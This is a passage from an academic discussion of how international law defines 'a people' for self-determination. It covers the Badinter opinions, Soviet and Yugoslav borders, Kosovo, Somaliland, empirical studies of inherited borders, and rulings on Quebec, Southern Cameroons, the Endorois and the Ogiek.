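Pellet welcomes this as a "second breath" for self-determination. He takes it to show that a people need no longer mean the whole population of a state, and that communities inside a state can have their identity recognised without moving its borders. The proposal about nationality did take the unusual step of separating membership of a people from residence in its territory. But Pellet overstates what the opinion achieved, because the Serbs had asked to decide the status of the places where they lived and received mostly the rights that minorities already had.

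Opinion 3 turned the boundaries between the republics into international frontiers. The Commission cited the Chamber's passage on "fratricidal struggles" as authority, but ended the quotation at those words. The rest of the original sentence attributes the struggles to challenges to frontiers after the administering power withdraws, and no such power had withdrawn from Yugoslavia. The omission makes the precedent look closer to the Yugoslav case than it was, but it does not prove the Commission wrong, since the previous sentence of the judgment refers to independence wherever it occurs.

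The Commission also relied on Article 5 of the Yugoslav constitution, under which nobody could alter a republic's territory without its consent. Radan (2000), in *Post-Secession International Borders*, rejects every legal basis the Commission gave, including this one. The same article protected Yugoslavia's external frontier, which could not change unless all the republics and provinces agreed. It is odd to enforce one half of an article while the country's breakup overrides the other. In the Commission's defence, the republics had at least accepted these boundaries as members of a federation, whereas Upper Volta had not accepted its own in that way.

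Woźnica (2025) holds that the Commission's work cannot be understood apart from the politics around it. The Community's behaviour supports this view. The Commission had a reservation about minority rights in Croatia but found that Macedonia met the conditions for recognition. The Community still recognised Croatia within days, and made Macedonia wait because Greece objected to its name.

The rule did not prevent the war it was meant to prevent. Serb forces tried to carve a territory out of Bosnia by killing and expelling its non-Serb inhabitants, and about 100,000 people died in the war. The Dayton agreement of 1995 kept Bosnia's external frontier but divided the country into two entities, largely along the lines the war had produced. Those who had tried to change the frontier by force gained neither a new state nor union with Serbia. Well-informed people still disagree about whether an offer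 to negotiate the boundary in 1991 would have saved lives or only started the fighting sooner.

### The Soviet republics

The Soviet Union's 15 union republics also became states within their existing boundaries, whether or not they had been colonies. The Commonwealth of Independent States, which most of them then formed, adopted a charter in 1993 that recognised existing frontiers.

Only union republics, the highest rank in the Soviet federation, benefited. Moscow had assigned these ranks and had sometimes changed them.

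| Territory | Population in 1989 | Soviet rank | After 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.6 million | Union republic from 1940 | Independent |
| Kazakhstan | 16.5 million | Autonomous republic within Russia until 1936, then union republic | Independent |
| Karelia | 0.8 million | Union republic from 1940 to 1956, then autonomous republic within Russia | Part of Russia |
| Tatarstan | 3.6 million | Autonomous republic within Russia | Part of Russia |
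| Chechnya and Ingushetia | 1.3 million | Autonomous republic within Russia | Part of Russia, after two wars in Chechnya |

The Tatars were more numerous than the Estonians, had their own language and religion, and voted for sovereignty in 1992, but Tatarstan was not a union republic. Kazakhstan would have been in the same position if Stalin had not made it a union republic in 1936.

The boundaries were as arbitrary as the ranks. Ratner mentions Nikita Khrushchev's transfer of Crimea from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, and the transfer of a large area from Kazakhstan to Uzbekistan in 1963. These changes had little effect on daily life when Moscow made them, and nobody expected the new boundaries to become international frontiers. LSE's *How the Badinter Commission on Yugoslavia laid the roots for Crimea's secession* (2015) traces Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 to the Badinter opinions, above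 all Opinion 2. But that opinion rules out changing the frontiers that existed at independence unless the states concerned agree. Crimea was inside Ukraine in 1991, so the opinion's text does not justify what Russia did.

### Kosovo

Kosovo, whose population was about nine-tenths Albanian, was a province of Serbia and not a republic, so the Badinter rule did not apply to it. But the 1974 constitution gave it nearly all the powers of a republic, and the same Article 5 barred changes to its territory without its consent. The Commission's constitutional argument would therefore have covered Kosovo's boundary too, though nobody asked the Commission to decide that.

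Serbia ended Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. After a war and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, Security Council Resolution 1244 placed Kosovo under UN administration in 1999, while reaffirming Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. Kosovo declared independence in 2008. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not broken international law. The Court did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to secede or had become a state. About half of the UN's members recognise Kosovo, but Serbia, Russia and China do not.

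An ethnocultural definition would support the Kosovo Albanians' claim to leave Serbia, but with different borders from the ones Kosovo has. Albanians also form a majority in Albania and in parts of North Macedonia and southern Serbia, while the north of Kosovo is mainly Serb. Kosovo instead kept the boundary of the old province, Serb districts included, so it broke Serbia's inherited border but preserved the provincial one within it. Its constitution also forbids union with any other state. In 2018 the presidents of Serbia and Kosovo discussed adjusting the line, perhaps by exchanging Serb and Albanian districts. The idea failed amid opposition at home and from foreign governments, especially Germany's, that feared similar demands in Bosnia and North Macedonia.

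### Somaliland

Somaliland, in the north-west of Somalia, bases its claim to statehood on a colonial border, although its people share their language, religion and ethnicity with other Somalis. Britain ruled it as a protectorate, while Italy ruled the south. British Somaliland became independent on 26 June 1960 and joined the former Italian territory five days later to form the Somali Republic. In 1991, after a civil war in which government forces had bombed its main city, Hargeisa, Somaliland declared itself independent again, and it has governed itself since.

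Somaliland has a weak case under the ethnocultural definition, because the people would be either all Somalis, including those in Ethiopia, Kenya and Djibouti, or a single clan such as the Isaaq, who are the majority in Somaliland. Its government instead makes the territorial argument that Somaliland is a former colony that was briefly a state, that its borders are those of 26 June 1960, and that it is leaving a union that it entered voluntarily and that was never properly completed in law. An African Union mission reported in 2005 that the case was unique in African history and should not be treated as opening a Pandora's box.

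The Cairo resolution can support either side, because it protects borders existing "on their achievement of national independence" and Somaliland achieved independence twice, first alone and then as part of Somalia. Yusuf's opinion favours Somalia, arguing that the African rule protects the territory of states that emerged from decolonisation, including those formed by mergers, and naming the union of British and Italian Somaliland as an example. A defender of Somaliland can answer that it was already a state when it merged. Eritrea is an encouraging precedent for Somaliland, since it had also been a separate colony before being joined to a larger neighbour, and it became independent in 1993 within its old Italian borders. But Ethiopia had agreed to a referendum in Eritrea, and Somalia has never agreed to one in Somaliland.

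In December 2025 Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland. Somalia and the chair of the African Union Commission rejected the recognition, and the chair cited the 1964 Cairo resolution on inherited borders. In 2026 Somaliland remained outside both the UN and the African Union. Somalia voted against the Cairo resolution because colonial borders divided the Somalis, but it now needs the resolution to support its claim to Somaliland.

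The old British border is also disputed inside Somaliland. Many members of the Dhulbahante clan, which lives in the east, want to belong to Somalia, and the clan's forces drove Somaliland's army out of the area around Las Anod in 2023. Somaliland's government treats the Dhulbahante as part of its people because Britain once ruled them, much as Somalia treats the people of Hargeisa as part of its own.

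### Ratner's objection and the replies

Ratner's central objection is that administrative boundaries and international frontiers serve different purposes. A provincial boundary helps a government organise its work. People cross it freely to trade, marry or go to school, and the central government can step in if the authorities on one side mistreat a minority. Those who drew it may have done so carelessly, because its location mattered little. Once it becomes a frontier, crossing it may require a passport, and the central government can no longer intervene. Ratner therefore sees no reason to assume that a good provincial boundary makes a good frontier, and he thinks that applying uti possidetis automatically leaves large groups trapped in states they never wanted to join.

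He would start from the existing line and ask how old it is, how it was drawn, and whether the resulting states would be viable. If the line did poorly on these criteria, the parties would negotiate changes, with a vote in the disputed districts if necessary.

The simplest argument for inherited borders is that somebody has to govern each village on the day after independence. Shaw (1997), in *Peoples, Territorialism and Boundaries*, defends uti possidetis as a presumption that prevents a gap in authority while leaving states free to agree on changes later. Pellet makes the same point about the Badinter opinions when he writes that stability does not mean intangibility. But the freedom to agree does little for a group on the wrong side of the line, since the government that benefits from the line has no reason to give anything up. David Owen, who tried to negotiate peace in Yugoslavia for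 the European Community, complained that the refusal to discuss the internal boundaries had made compromise much harder, and Ratner cites him in support.

Another reply is that in mixed areas no better line exists. Bosnia's 1991 census recorded a population that was 44 per cent Muslim, 31 per cent Serb and 17 per cent Croat, and many districts had no majority. A boundary that placed most Serbs in Serbia would also have placed hundreds of thousands of non-Serbs there. Awarding land by ethnic majority would also have rewarded anyone who created a majority by expulsion. This reply is strong for central Bosnia but much weaker for a compact group next to a border, such as the Russians of north-eastern Estonia. Ratner's test was designed to distinguish these cases.

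Ratner's description also fits some boundaries better than others. France drew the districts of French West Africa mainly for its own convenience, but the Soviet and Yugoslav leaders drew their republics partly around nationalities and named most of them after those nationalities. When the republics became states, uti possidetis preserved borders that earlier governments had drawn in a rough attempt to apply the ethnocultural definition. This helps to explain why a rule that ignores ethnicity produced nation-states such as Estonia and Slovenia, and it makes the rule look more successful at satisfying national feeling than it is.

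Defenders and critics of uti possidetis mostly agree that peace is what matters, but they disagree about whether inherited borders produce it. Researchers have tested parts of the claim that they do.

### Do inherited borders prevent disputes between states?

Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders that secession, partition and the use of force created in the twentieth century. They found that most followed older administrative frontiers rather than ethnic lines or natural defences such as mountains. Borders that followed administrative frontiers led to fewer territorial disputes later, and when a dispute did arise, the two states were much less likely to threaten or use force.

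Their explanation is that an old line solves two problems. In the short term, it spares the parties from bargaining over countless possible lines, each of which would suit one side better. In the long term, it helps both sides coordinate, because officials, police and landowners already know where the line is and can tell when someone crosses it. On this account, the line's origin hardly matters as long as everyone knows where the line is, so a frontier that a French governor drew for convenience works as well as any other.

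This is the best evidence for the Chamber's claim about stability, but part of the difference may come from the relationship between the neighbours and not from the border. Neighbours who accept an old line may already be on better terms than neighbours who fight until one of them imposes a new line. Carter and Goemans themselves write in *The temporal dynamics of new international borders* (2014) that researchers have barely begun to identify how borders produce disputes. Their outcome is also limited to conflict between states, so an undisputed border counts as a success even if the government is fighting its own population inside it.

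The limit matters in Africa, where few governments have gone to war to take land from a neighbour but many have fought civil wars. Jeffrey Herbst, a political scientist whom Ratner cites, argued that secure borders let a government claim the whole country as long as it held the capital. Such a government had less need to build roads, courts or loyalty in distant provinces. Promises to respect borders have not ended attempts to take land elsewhere, either. *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory* notes that conquest succeeded much less often during the twentieth century, but states kept trying.

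### What happens to groups that a border divides?

In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (2016), Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou compared political violence since 1997 in African ethnic homelands split by today's borders and in unsplit ones. They used the anthropologist George Murdock's 1959 map of 825 precolonial homelands. They counted a group as split if more than a tenth of its homeland lay in a second country, and more than a quarter of the groups met this test.

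Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked whether split and unsplit groups had differed before the borders were drawn, since Europeans might have tended to divide groups that were already violent. The split homelands were larger and had more lakes and rivers, but otherwise the groups looked alike, which fits the usual account of European diplomats drawing borders across land they did not know. After accounting for these differences, the study found more violence in split homelands, and it lasted longer and killed more people. Armies from neighbouring countries also intervened there more often. Governments discriminated more against split groups, whose members were poorer in household surveys.

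*Artificial States*, by Alberto Alesina, William Easterly and Janina Matuszeski (2011), compares whole countries. It measures how artificial a state's borders are by the share of the population that belongs to groups divided by a border, and by how straight the borders are, on the reasoning that lines drawn with a ruler are straight and those shaped by rivers, mountains and local bargaining are crooked. Countries with more artificial borders did worse on several measures of economic and political success. This is weaker evidence than the African comparison, because countries differ in many ways that the study could not control for. Desert countries, for example, tend to have both straight borders and low incomes.

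*Redemption through Rebellion* (2022), by Lars-Erik Cederman, Seraina Rüegger and Guy Schvitz, finds that groups divided by state borders are more prone to conflict, especially if they were once united. In *Shaping States into Nations* (2023), Carl Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman used maps of ethnic settlement in Europe since 1855 to study where borders move. An ethnic boundary between two places made it more likely that a state border would later separate them, often through secession. They found something similar in Asia, but not in Africa or the Americas, where governments have relied most on uti possidetis. The rule may have prevented border changes like those in Europe, although colonial rule, sparse settlement and weaker nationalist movements could also explain the difference.

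### What the evidence can tell us about redrawing borders

The finding that old lines seem to reduce conflict is compatible with the finding that many old lines split groups and increase it, because the two rest on different comparisons. Carter and Goemans compare new borders that follow old lines with new borders that do not. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou compare groups that a border divides with groups that it happens to miss. A state with inherited frontiers could easily have peaceful relations with its neighbours and a rebellion in a border province.

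Neither comparison shows what would happen if governments moved a border to fit an ethnic group. The unsplit African groups did not receive their own states, and most are minorities in states with dozens of groups, so the study estimates the benefit of being undivided, not of having a nation state. Moving a border also creates new divisions. Suppose that 50,000 members of group A live among group B in the border district of Colony T. Transferring the district to N reunites B but splits A, and those 50,000 people become a minority in a country they voted not to join. If splitting a group causes violence, the study gives reason to expect that some of the violence would move to the new border.

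Data on borders that have been in place for decades also leave out the harm done when those borders were changed. When Britain partitioned India in 1947, it drew the new frontier mainly by the religious majority in each district. Some 12 to 15 million people fled across it, and hundreds of thousands died. Many European states match their nations closely today partly because governments expelled or killed minorities. Comparing peaceful, homogeneous countries with violent, mixed ones therefore leaves out the violence that made some of the first group homogeneous.

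Redrawing borders has sometimes gone well. In 1920 an international commission supervised votes in Schleswig, which Denmark and Germany had disputed for most of a century. The northern zone chose Denmark by about 75 per cent and the middle zone chose Germany by about 80 per cent. The new border followed the line between the zones and is still in place. But Danes and Germans in Schleswig lived in fairly compact areas, Germany had just lost a war and could not resist, and outsiders ran the vote. Minorities remained on both sides, and the two governments later guaranteed their rights. Few places where people now want to move a border meet all these conditions, and no study has enough similar cases to show which are essential.

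## Ethnocultural definitions in courts and expert bodies

Moving a border to fit a people, as Denmark and Germany did in Schleswig, requires a way to distinguish peoples from other groups. The UN General Assembly never adopted an ethnocultural definition, but experts have proposed criteria for one. Since the 1990s, judges and human rights commissioners have used such criteria to decide claims by groups inside independent states. They have recognised several of these groups as peoples but have not given any of them a right to secede.

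### The UNESCO and Cristescu criteria

The experts who met at UNESCO in Paris in November 1989 included Gros Espiell, and Michael Kirby, an Australian judge, chaired them. Their description of a people, in UNESCO's *Final Report and Recommendations* (1990), has four parts:

1. The members share some or all of seven features: a historical tradition, a racial or ethnic identity, a culture, a language, a religion or ideology, a connection with a territory, and an economic life.
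2. The group has a certain size. It may be as small as the population of a micro-state, but people who have simply formed an association inside a country do not qualify.
3. The members collectively have the will to count as a people, or are conscious of being one.
4. Possibly, the group also has institutions or other means of expressing its common features and its will.

Because "some" of the seven features are enough, two groups can pass the first part without sharing any feature. One might be a scattered group with its own language and religion, and the other a mixed population that shares a territory and an economy. The condition of will therefore excludes many groups that the first part lets in. German-speaking Swiss share a language, a territory and much of their history, but few want to be a people apart from other Swiss.

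Cristescu's 1981 study for the UN requires a people to have a clear identity and a relationship with a territory, whereas the UNESCO experts listed territory as one feature among seven. The Roma have a language, traditions and activists who in 2000 declared them a nation without a territory, so they have a good claim to be a people by the UNESCO experts' criteria but not by Cristescu's.

Cristescu did not list a group's will to be a people. A test based only on objective features, such as language or descent, can classify a group as a people even if it does not wish to be one. If will alone were enough, the residents of a rich suburb could declare themselves a people, perhaps to avoid sharing their taxes. The UNESCO experts required both objective features and will. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors Africa's main human rights treaty, required the same in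 substance in two 2009 decisions. The Supreme Court of Canada mentioned only language and culture, as examples, when it considered Quebec.

The UNESCO experts also suggested that different groups may be peoples "for different purposes of international law", depending on what each right protects. A group could then have a people's right to its culture or land without a right to found a state. Most later rulings reached a similar position, though the judges rarely explained it so clearly.

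### Quebec

In October 1995, voters in Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, rejected a proposal for sovereignty by 50.6 per cent to 49.4. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, meaning without first negotiating with the rest of Canada. The Court answered in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998).

In Reference re Secession of Quebec (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a people "may include only a portion of the population of an existing state". It noted that the documents on self-determination use "people" alongside "nation" and "state", which suggests that the words differ in meaning. The same documents already protect the territory of existing states, so the court reasoned that a right belonging only to a state's whole population would add little and would offer no remedy to the groups that might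 need one. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with a strictly territorial definition, at least outside the colonies.

The judges then declined to decide whether Quebecers are a people. They noted that much of Quebec's population shares a language and culture, but that other groups in Quebec and in Canada do too. They left open whether a Quebec people would include everyone in the province or only some of its residents. The Badinter Commission had been similarly cautious when it gave the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia minority rights without saying whether they were a people.

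The court could leave these questions open because the answers would not have changed the result. A people normally exercises self-determination inside its existing state, the judges held, and has a right to secede only in three situations:

1. The people lives under colonial rule.
2. It suffers alien subjugation, domination or exploitation, for example under military occupation.
3. Possibly, its state denies it any meaningful exercise of self-determination at home.

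The court did not decide whether the law recognises the last of these, because Quebec was far from meeting it. Quebecers had been prime minister for almost 40 of the previous 50 years, and the chief justice was also a Quebecer. Quebec refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue against the federal government, and even that lawyer agreed that Quebecers were not an oppressed people.

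Canada's constitution gave Quebec more than international law did. The Supreme Court of Canada held that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted for secession on a clear question, the federal government and the other provinces would have to negotiate, but would not have to agree to secession.

This duty depends on a vote by the whole population of a province, so in practice the court used a territorial electorate. By most estimates about 60 per cent of French speakers voted yes in 1995, so a count of French speakers alone would have favoured sovereignty. The Cree, who live in the north of the province, held their own vote days before the main one, and more than 96 per cent of voters chose to stay in Canada. The judges acknowledged the Cree and Inuit concern about the boundaries of a seceding Quebec but left it to the negotiations.

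In 2000 Quebec's legislature passed a statute declaring that the Quebec people has the right to self-determination. Keith Henderson, a former leader of a party of English-speaking Quebecers, challenged it in court. In 2021 Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld the statute, on the understanding that it does not authorise unilateral secession. EFA (2021), a European party of autonomy and independence movements, calls the ruling legal recognition of the right to self-determination. That is true only if the right excludes unilateral secession, which is what most of the party's members would like to use it for.

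### Katanga and Southern Cameroons

The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives peoples rights to existence, self-determination, natural resources and development. Its drafters deliberately left "people" undefined. The African Commission hears complaints under the treaty and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights first ruled on secession in *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire*. In 1992 Gerard Moke, the president of the congress, asked the Commission to recognise the independence of Katanga, a mining province that had already tried to secede in the 1960s. In a 1995 decision barely a page long, the Commission said it was "immaterial" whether the Katangese were one ethnic group or several. It said self-determination can take forms including independence, federalism, local government and a unitary state, as long as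 a people's choice takes account of sovereignty and territorial integrity.

The Commission then held that Katanga had to choose a form of self-determination compatible with Zaire's unity. It lacked evidence of human rights violations serious enough to call Zaire's territorial integrity into question, and evidence that Zaire had denied the Katangese a part in government. This reasoning seems to allow the opposite result where such evidence exists, but the Commission did not say so directly. Moke's complaint was a poor test of this, because he alleged no abuse apart from the denial of self-determination itself. Weldehaimanot (2012), in *The ACHPR in the Case of Southern Cameroons*, describes the case as an opportunity to spell out what self-determination means after colonialism. The Commission made little use of that opportunity, and did not say whether the Katangese were a people.

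In 2009 the Commission did answer that question for the English-speaking west of Cameroon, the former British territory that had voted to join Cameroon in 1961. Kevin Gunme and others complained that Cameroon had annexed the territory and discriminated against its inhabitants. They claimed to be a separate people, citing the English language, the common law and the history of British administration. Cameroon replied that these were merely legacies of British rule. It argued that the south of the region belonged to the Sawa cultural area and the north to the Grassfields, so no people of Southern Cameroons existed in ethnic terms.

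In *Gunme v. Cameroon*, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights rejected the strict version of the ethnocultural definition on which Cameroon relied. The Commission used the UNESCO list as a non-binding guide. It found that Southern Cameroonians shared a history, a linguistic tradition, a territory and a political outlook and, "more importantly", that they identified themselves as a people. In its view, ethnic traits could help to identify a people but could not settle the matter alone, and outsiders could recognise a people's identity but had no right to deny it.

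The case shows how a colonial boundary, the basis of the territorial definition, can also create the shared traits that the ethnocultural definition requires. Britain governed the territory separately from French Cameroon for some forty years, and its schools and courts gave people from different ethnic groups a common second language and legal tradition. By 2009 this group met the UNESCO criteria.

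The Commission recognised Southern Cameroonians as a people and found that Cameroon had violated several of their rights, partly by moving businesses and economic projects to the French-speaking regions. But it said it could not "envisage, condone or encourage secession". It applied the conditions from the Katanga case and found that Cameroon had not shut the group out of government, because Southern Cameroonians sat in the National Assembly. Its reasoning is inconsistent, because it rules out secession altogether in some paragraphs but in others considers whether the complainants have shown enough oppression to justify it.

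The Commission added that even federalism or self-government would have to take into account the will of the country's "entire population". French speakers make up about 80 per cent of Cameroonians, so they would have a large say in any new status for the English-speaking minority. A people's right to choose its political status is much weaker when it needs the support of the majority from which it wants more distance.

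The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights recommended that Cameroon end discrimination, spread national projects fairly, try defendants in a language they understand and negotiate with the two main separatist organisations. It told those organisations to abandon secession and become political parties. It also warned that refusing to acknowledge the group's identity might only postpone a solution. Lawyers and teachers began protesting in 2016, the government repressed the protests, and in 2017 separatists declared an independent state called Ambazonia. The war that followed has killed more than 6,000 people. In February 2017 the Commission received another complaint, *Divine Chi and 74 Others v. Cameroon*. The complainants acted for the people of the former UN trust territory, so they identified their people by colonial territory rather than by language or culture.

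### The Endorois and the Ogiek

Two Kenyan groups that wanted land, not independence, did better. The Endorois are about 60,000 herders who lived around Lake Bogoria in the Rift Valley until the government made the area a game reserve in 1973 and removed them. When they complained, Kenya disputed that they were a distinct community. It said they were one of four clans of the Tugen, part of the larger Kalenjin tribe, and that all four shared a language and names.

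The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2009) again referred to the UNESCO features and to a group's consciousness of being a people. It also used four criteria that its own working group had developed for indigenous peoples:

1. They occupy and use a specific territory.
2. They voluntarily keep up a distinct culture.
3. They identify themselves as a distinct group, and other groups recognise them as one.
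4. They have experienced subjugation, marginalisation, dispossession, exclusion or discrimination.

The group need not have arrived first, because the Commission thought that original occupation is not always relevant in Africa. Ndahinda notes that the Commission found the Endorois to be both a people and an indigenous people. It held that Kenya had violated their rights to property, religion, culture, resources and development, and recommended that Kenya recognise their ownership, return their ancestral land, let them use the lake and its pastures freely, and pay compensation and royalties. The recommendations were not binding, and the Endorois had to keep campaigning for years to get Kenya to carry them out.

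The Ogiek traditionally lived by hunting and collecting honey in the Mau Forest. In 2009 Kenya ordered them to leave. Their case reached the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments bind the states that accept its jurisdiction. In 2017 the Court held that the Ogiek were an indigenous population and that Kenya had violated their rights to land, culture, religion, resources and development. In 2022 it ordered Kenya to pay about 158 million shillings (then about 1.3 million dollars) and to give the Ogiek collective title to their ancestral land. Kenya evicted more Ogiek from the forest in late 2023.

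The Court also said that an ethnic group inside a state can count as a people under the African Charter as long as it does not call the state's sovereignty and territorial integrity into question without the state's consent. Taken literally, this condition means the Ogiek would stop being a people if they demanded independence, even though their language, history and way of life would be the same as before. The condition makes more sense as a limit on what a people may claim, but the judges put it in their account of who can be a people, which shows how closely they tied recognition to giving up secession.

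### The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples

The General Assembly made a similar bargain in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted on 13 September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all later endorsed it. The text began in a UN working group whose mandate was to consider both the similarities and the differences in the situations of indigenous peoples around the world (United Nations 1993). The Declaration does not define "indigenous".

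Article 3 repeats the opening of common Article 1 of the 1966 covenants almost word for word, but replaces "all peoples" with "indigenous peoples". Indigenous peoples therefore have the right to self-determination and may freely determine their political status. Article 4 connects this right with autonomy in their internal and local affairs. Article 46 bars reading the Declaration as authorising or encouraging any action that would break up an independent state or impair its political unity. African governments, which had delayed the vote for almost a year, obtained this wording because they were worried about borders, as they had been in Cairo in 1964.

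Article 46 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is stricter than the safeguard clause in Resolution 2625, because it protects a state's territory even if the government does not represent the whole people. An oppressed indigenous people would have to base a claim to secede on another source of law. The preamble helps a little, since it provides that nobody may use the Declaration to deny any people a right to self-determination that international law already gives it.

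States had taken a similar precaution in 1989, when the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on indigenous and tribal peoples. The convention uses the word "peoples" throughout, but under one clause the word has no implications for their rights under international law. The 2007 Declaration goes further because it explicitly grants self-determination. It covers groups such as the indigenous peoples of Peru. In the 1950s, supporters of the Belgian thesis had claimed UN protection for these peoples without proposing independence.

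Whether the bargain is a good one depends on what a group wants. Salomon, in *Self-determination in the Case Law of the African Commission*, warns that conflating self-determination with secession tends to reduce it to a territorial meaning. The Endorois and Ogiek cases support him, since these groups had asked for control of land and a share in decisions. The Ogiek won collective ownership of land, which is substantially different from the individual rights to culture that members of minorities have. The bargain offers much less to groups like the Southern Cameroonians, whose claim was about political status from the beginning.

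### Biafra and Bangladesh

The rulings leave open whether severe oppression could give a people a right to secede, and no international court has allowed a secession on that ground. Biafra's attempt to secede from Nigeria and Bangladesh's from Pakistan, both outside the colonial context, show how governments reacted when the oppression was severe.

| | Biafra | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the state that tried to leave | Nigeria's Eastern Region | Pakistan's eastern province |
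| Share of the state's population | Over a fifth | More than half |
| Main group within it | Ibo, roughly two-thirds | Bengalis, nearly all |
| Violence before independence | Massacres of Ibo in the north, 1966 | Army attack on Dhaka, March 1971 |
| Position | Next to the rest of Nigeria | About 1,600 kilometres from West Pakistan, across India |
| Foreign army on its side | None | India's, in December 1971 |
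| Recognition during the war | Five states | India and Bhutan, in the last two weeks |
| Result | Defeat in January 1970 | Independence, and UN membership in 1974 |

Ethnicity explains little of the difference between the outcomes in Biafra and Bangladesh. The Ibo and the Bengalis both had their own language and a strong sense of themselves, and both would pass the UNESCO test. Biafra was more mixed, since about a third of its inhabitants belonged to other groups, such as the Ibibio and the Ijaw, many of whom feared Ibo rule and preferred Nigeria. But Bangladesh's borders did not match an ethnocultural people either, because tens of millions of Bengalis remained in India. Both movements claimed the territory of an existing province.

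Oppression is a better candidate. Mobs and soldiers killed thousands of Ibo in northern Nigeria in 1966, and more than a million fled to the east. Tanzania, one of the states that recognised Biafra, argued that the Ibo could no longer trust Nigeria to protect them. In Pakistan, the Awami League, which sought autonomy for the east, won a majority in the national assembly in December 1970. The military government refused to let the assembly meet, then sent the army against the province. Estimates of the death toll range from 300,000 to 3 million, and about 10 million people fled to India. Bangladesh could therefore have met both conditions from the Katanga case. Biafra's evidence was stronger on violence than on exclusion from government, since Ibo had held high office in Nigeria until 1966.

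The timing of the recognitions weakens this explanation. No state recognised Bangladesh during eight months of killing. On 7 December 1971, with Indian troops advancing, the General Assembly voted by 104 to 11, with 10 abstentions, for a ceasefire and for India and Pakistan to withdraw their forces to their own sides of the border. Governments would probably not have voted this way if they had believed that oppression gave the Bengalis a right to leave. Most recognised Bangladesh only after Pakistan's army in the east had surrendered on 16 December. China vetoed its admission to the UN in 1972, and the UN admitted it after Pakistan had recognised it.

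Distance helped Bangladesh gain independence in two ways. Pakistan had to supply its eastern army by a long route around India, while Nigeria could surround Biafra and blockade it until its people starved. Pakistan's government also looked more like a colonial power because it ruled a distant province with a different language, even though land rather than sea separated the two halves. But that distance had existed since 1947 and did not bring independence by itself.

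The wars best explain why Bangladesh became independent and Biafra did not. India defeated Pakistan's eastern army in 13 days, while Nigeria, armed by Britain and the Soviet Union, defeated Biafra, which had no foreign army fighting for it. Oppression and distance probably made governments readier to accept Bangladesh's independence, but two cases are too few to tell how much each contributed. The Supreme Court of Canada compared a successful secession to a squatter who eventually becomes the owner of the land. The law may come to recognise the new state, but that does not mean its people had a legal right to secede.

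### Objections to ethnocultural criteria

Critics fear that the UNESCO list lets too many groups qualify as peoples. Cameroon alone has more than 200 languages, and the speakers of most of them could claim to be peoples if "some or all" of the listed features is read loosely. The UNESCO experts answered the fear that such claims would undermine borders and peace by saying that governments had once called individual human rights dangerous and subversive too. This is a weak answer because individual rights do not compete for land as peoples' claims to statehood do.

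A better answer is that a long list of peoples is harmless if most of them can claim only land, culture and a voice in decisions. Wicomb and Smith (2011) ask whether the Endorois ruling could help other customary communities defend their land against mining companies, and argue that this is an urgent use for the African Charter. They see the many claims that worry critics as the purpose of the treaty. This answer does not work for anyone who wants the word "people" to identify who may decide on independence, because that use needs a short list. The courts have limited the number of claimants to statehood by denying secession rather than by defining peoples more narrowly.

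Another objection concerns where one group ends and the next begins. Ndahinda criticises the Endorois decision because the Commission used the names Endorois, Tugen and Kalenjin inconsistently and left questions about the group's identity unanswered. The criticism is fair, since the Endorois are arguably a people, part of a people, or part of a part of one, depending on whether the Endorois, the Tugen or the Kalenjin are taken to be the people. The function of the right offers a partial reply, because the families who had lost their land at Lake Bogoria were Endorois and not Kalenjin in general. But this reply works only where a specific wrong identifies the victims.

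Individuals can also dispute whether they belong to a people. Article 33 of the 2007 Declaration lets indigenous peoples, rather than states, decide their own membership according to their customs, but this may be hard on people whose membership is disputed. The Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, for example, admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez challenged the rule, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court left the matter to the tribe. The tribe denied her daughters membership even though they had grown up on the reservation and spoke its language, and so had most of the characteristics on the UNESCO list.

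Judges and officials are also badly placed to decide what a culture is. Kenya argued that the Ogiek were no longer distinct because their way of life had changed. The African Court replied that a culture can change and remain distinct. Had it agreed with Kenya, indigenous groups would have had to live as their grandparents did to keep their rights. Giving more weight to a group's own view of itself, as the Commission tried to do in *Gunme*, reduces the power of officials but makes it easier to qualify as a people. Stricter objective criteria reduce the number of peoples and return the decision to outsiders such as the Cameroonian government.

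A test based on a group's will still requires someone to express that will. UNESCO's experts pointed out that a people can act only through representatives, and that the forms this representation takes are poorly documented. In the Southern Cameroons case, the separatists relied on a petition they had organised in 1995, which they called a signature referendum. Cameroon relied on members of parliament, whom the separatists might not accept as representatives. An official vote could have settled what the group wanted, but someone would first have had to decide whether French speakers who had moved to the region and English speakers who had left it could vote.

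## Moral arguments for each definition

Political philosophers ask which groups ought to decide their own political status, whereas courts and commissions have asked what existing law gives a group. The philosophers' answers provide the main arguments for preferring one definition of a people to the other. Few philosophers argue about the word "people" itself, and several draw on both definitions.

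### Groups that shape their members' lives

Probably the most influential argument for the ethnocultural side comes from the philosophers Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*. They do not begin by defining a nation. They ask what would make self-government good for a group's members, and they compare nations with groups that plainly have no claim to a state, such as people who read fiction or the supporters of Tottenham's football club. They find six features that tend to go together:

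1. The group has a culture that covers many important parts of life, such as work, family, food, art and language.
2. People who grow up in the group absorb this culture, which shapes their tastes and the choices open to them.
3. Belonging depends partly on recognition by other members.
4. Membership matters a great deal to how members see themselves and how others see them.
5. People belong because of who they are, whatever they have or have not achieved.
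6. The group is too large for all its members to know one another.

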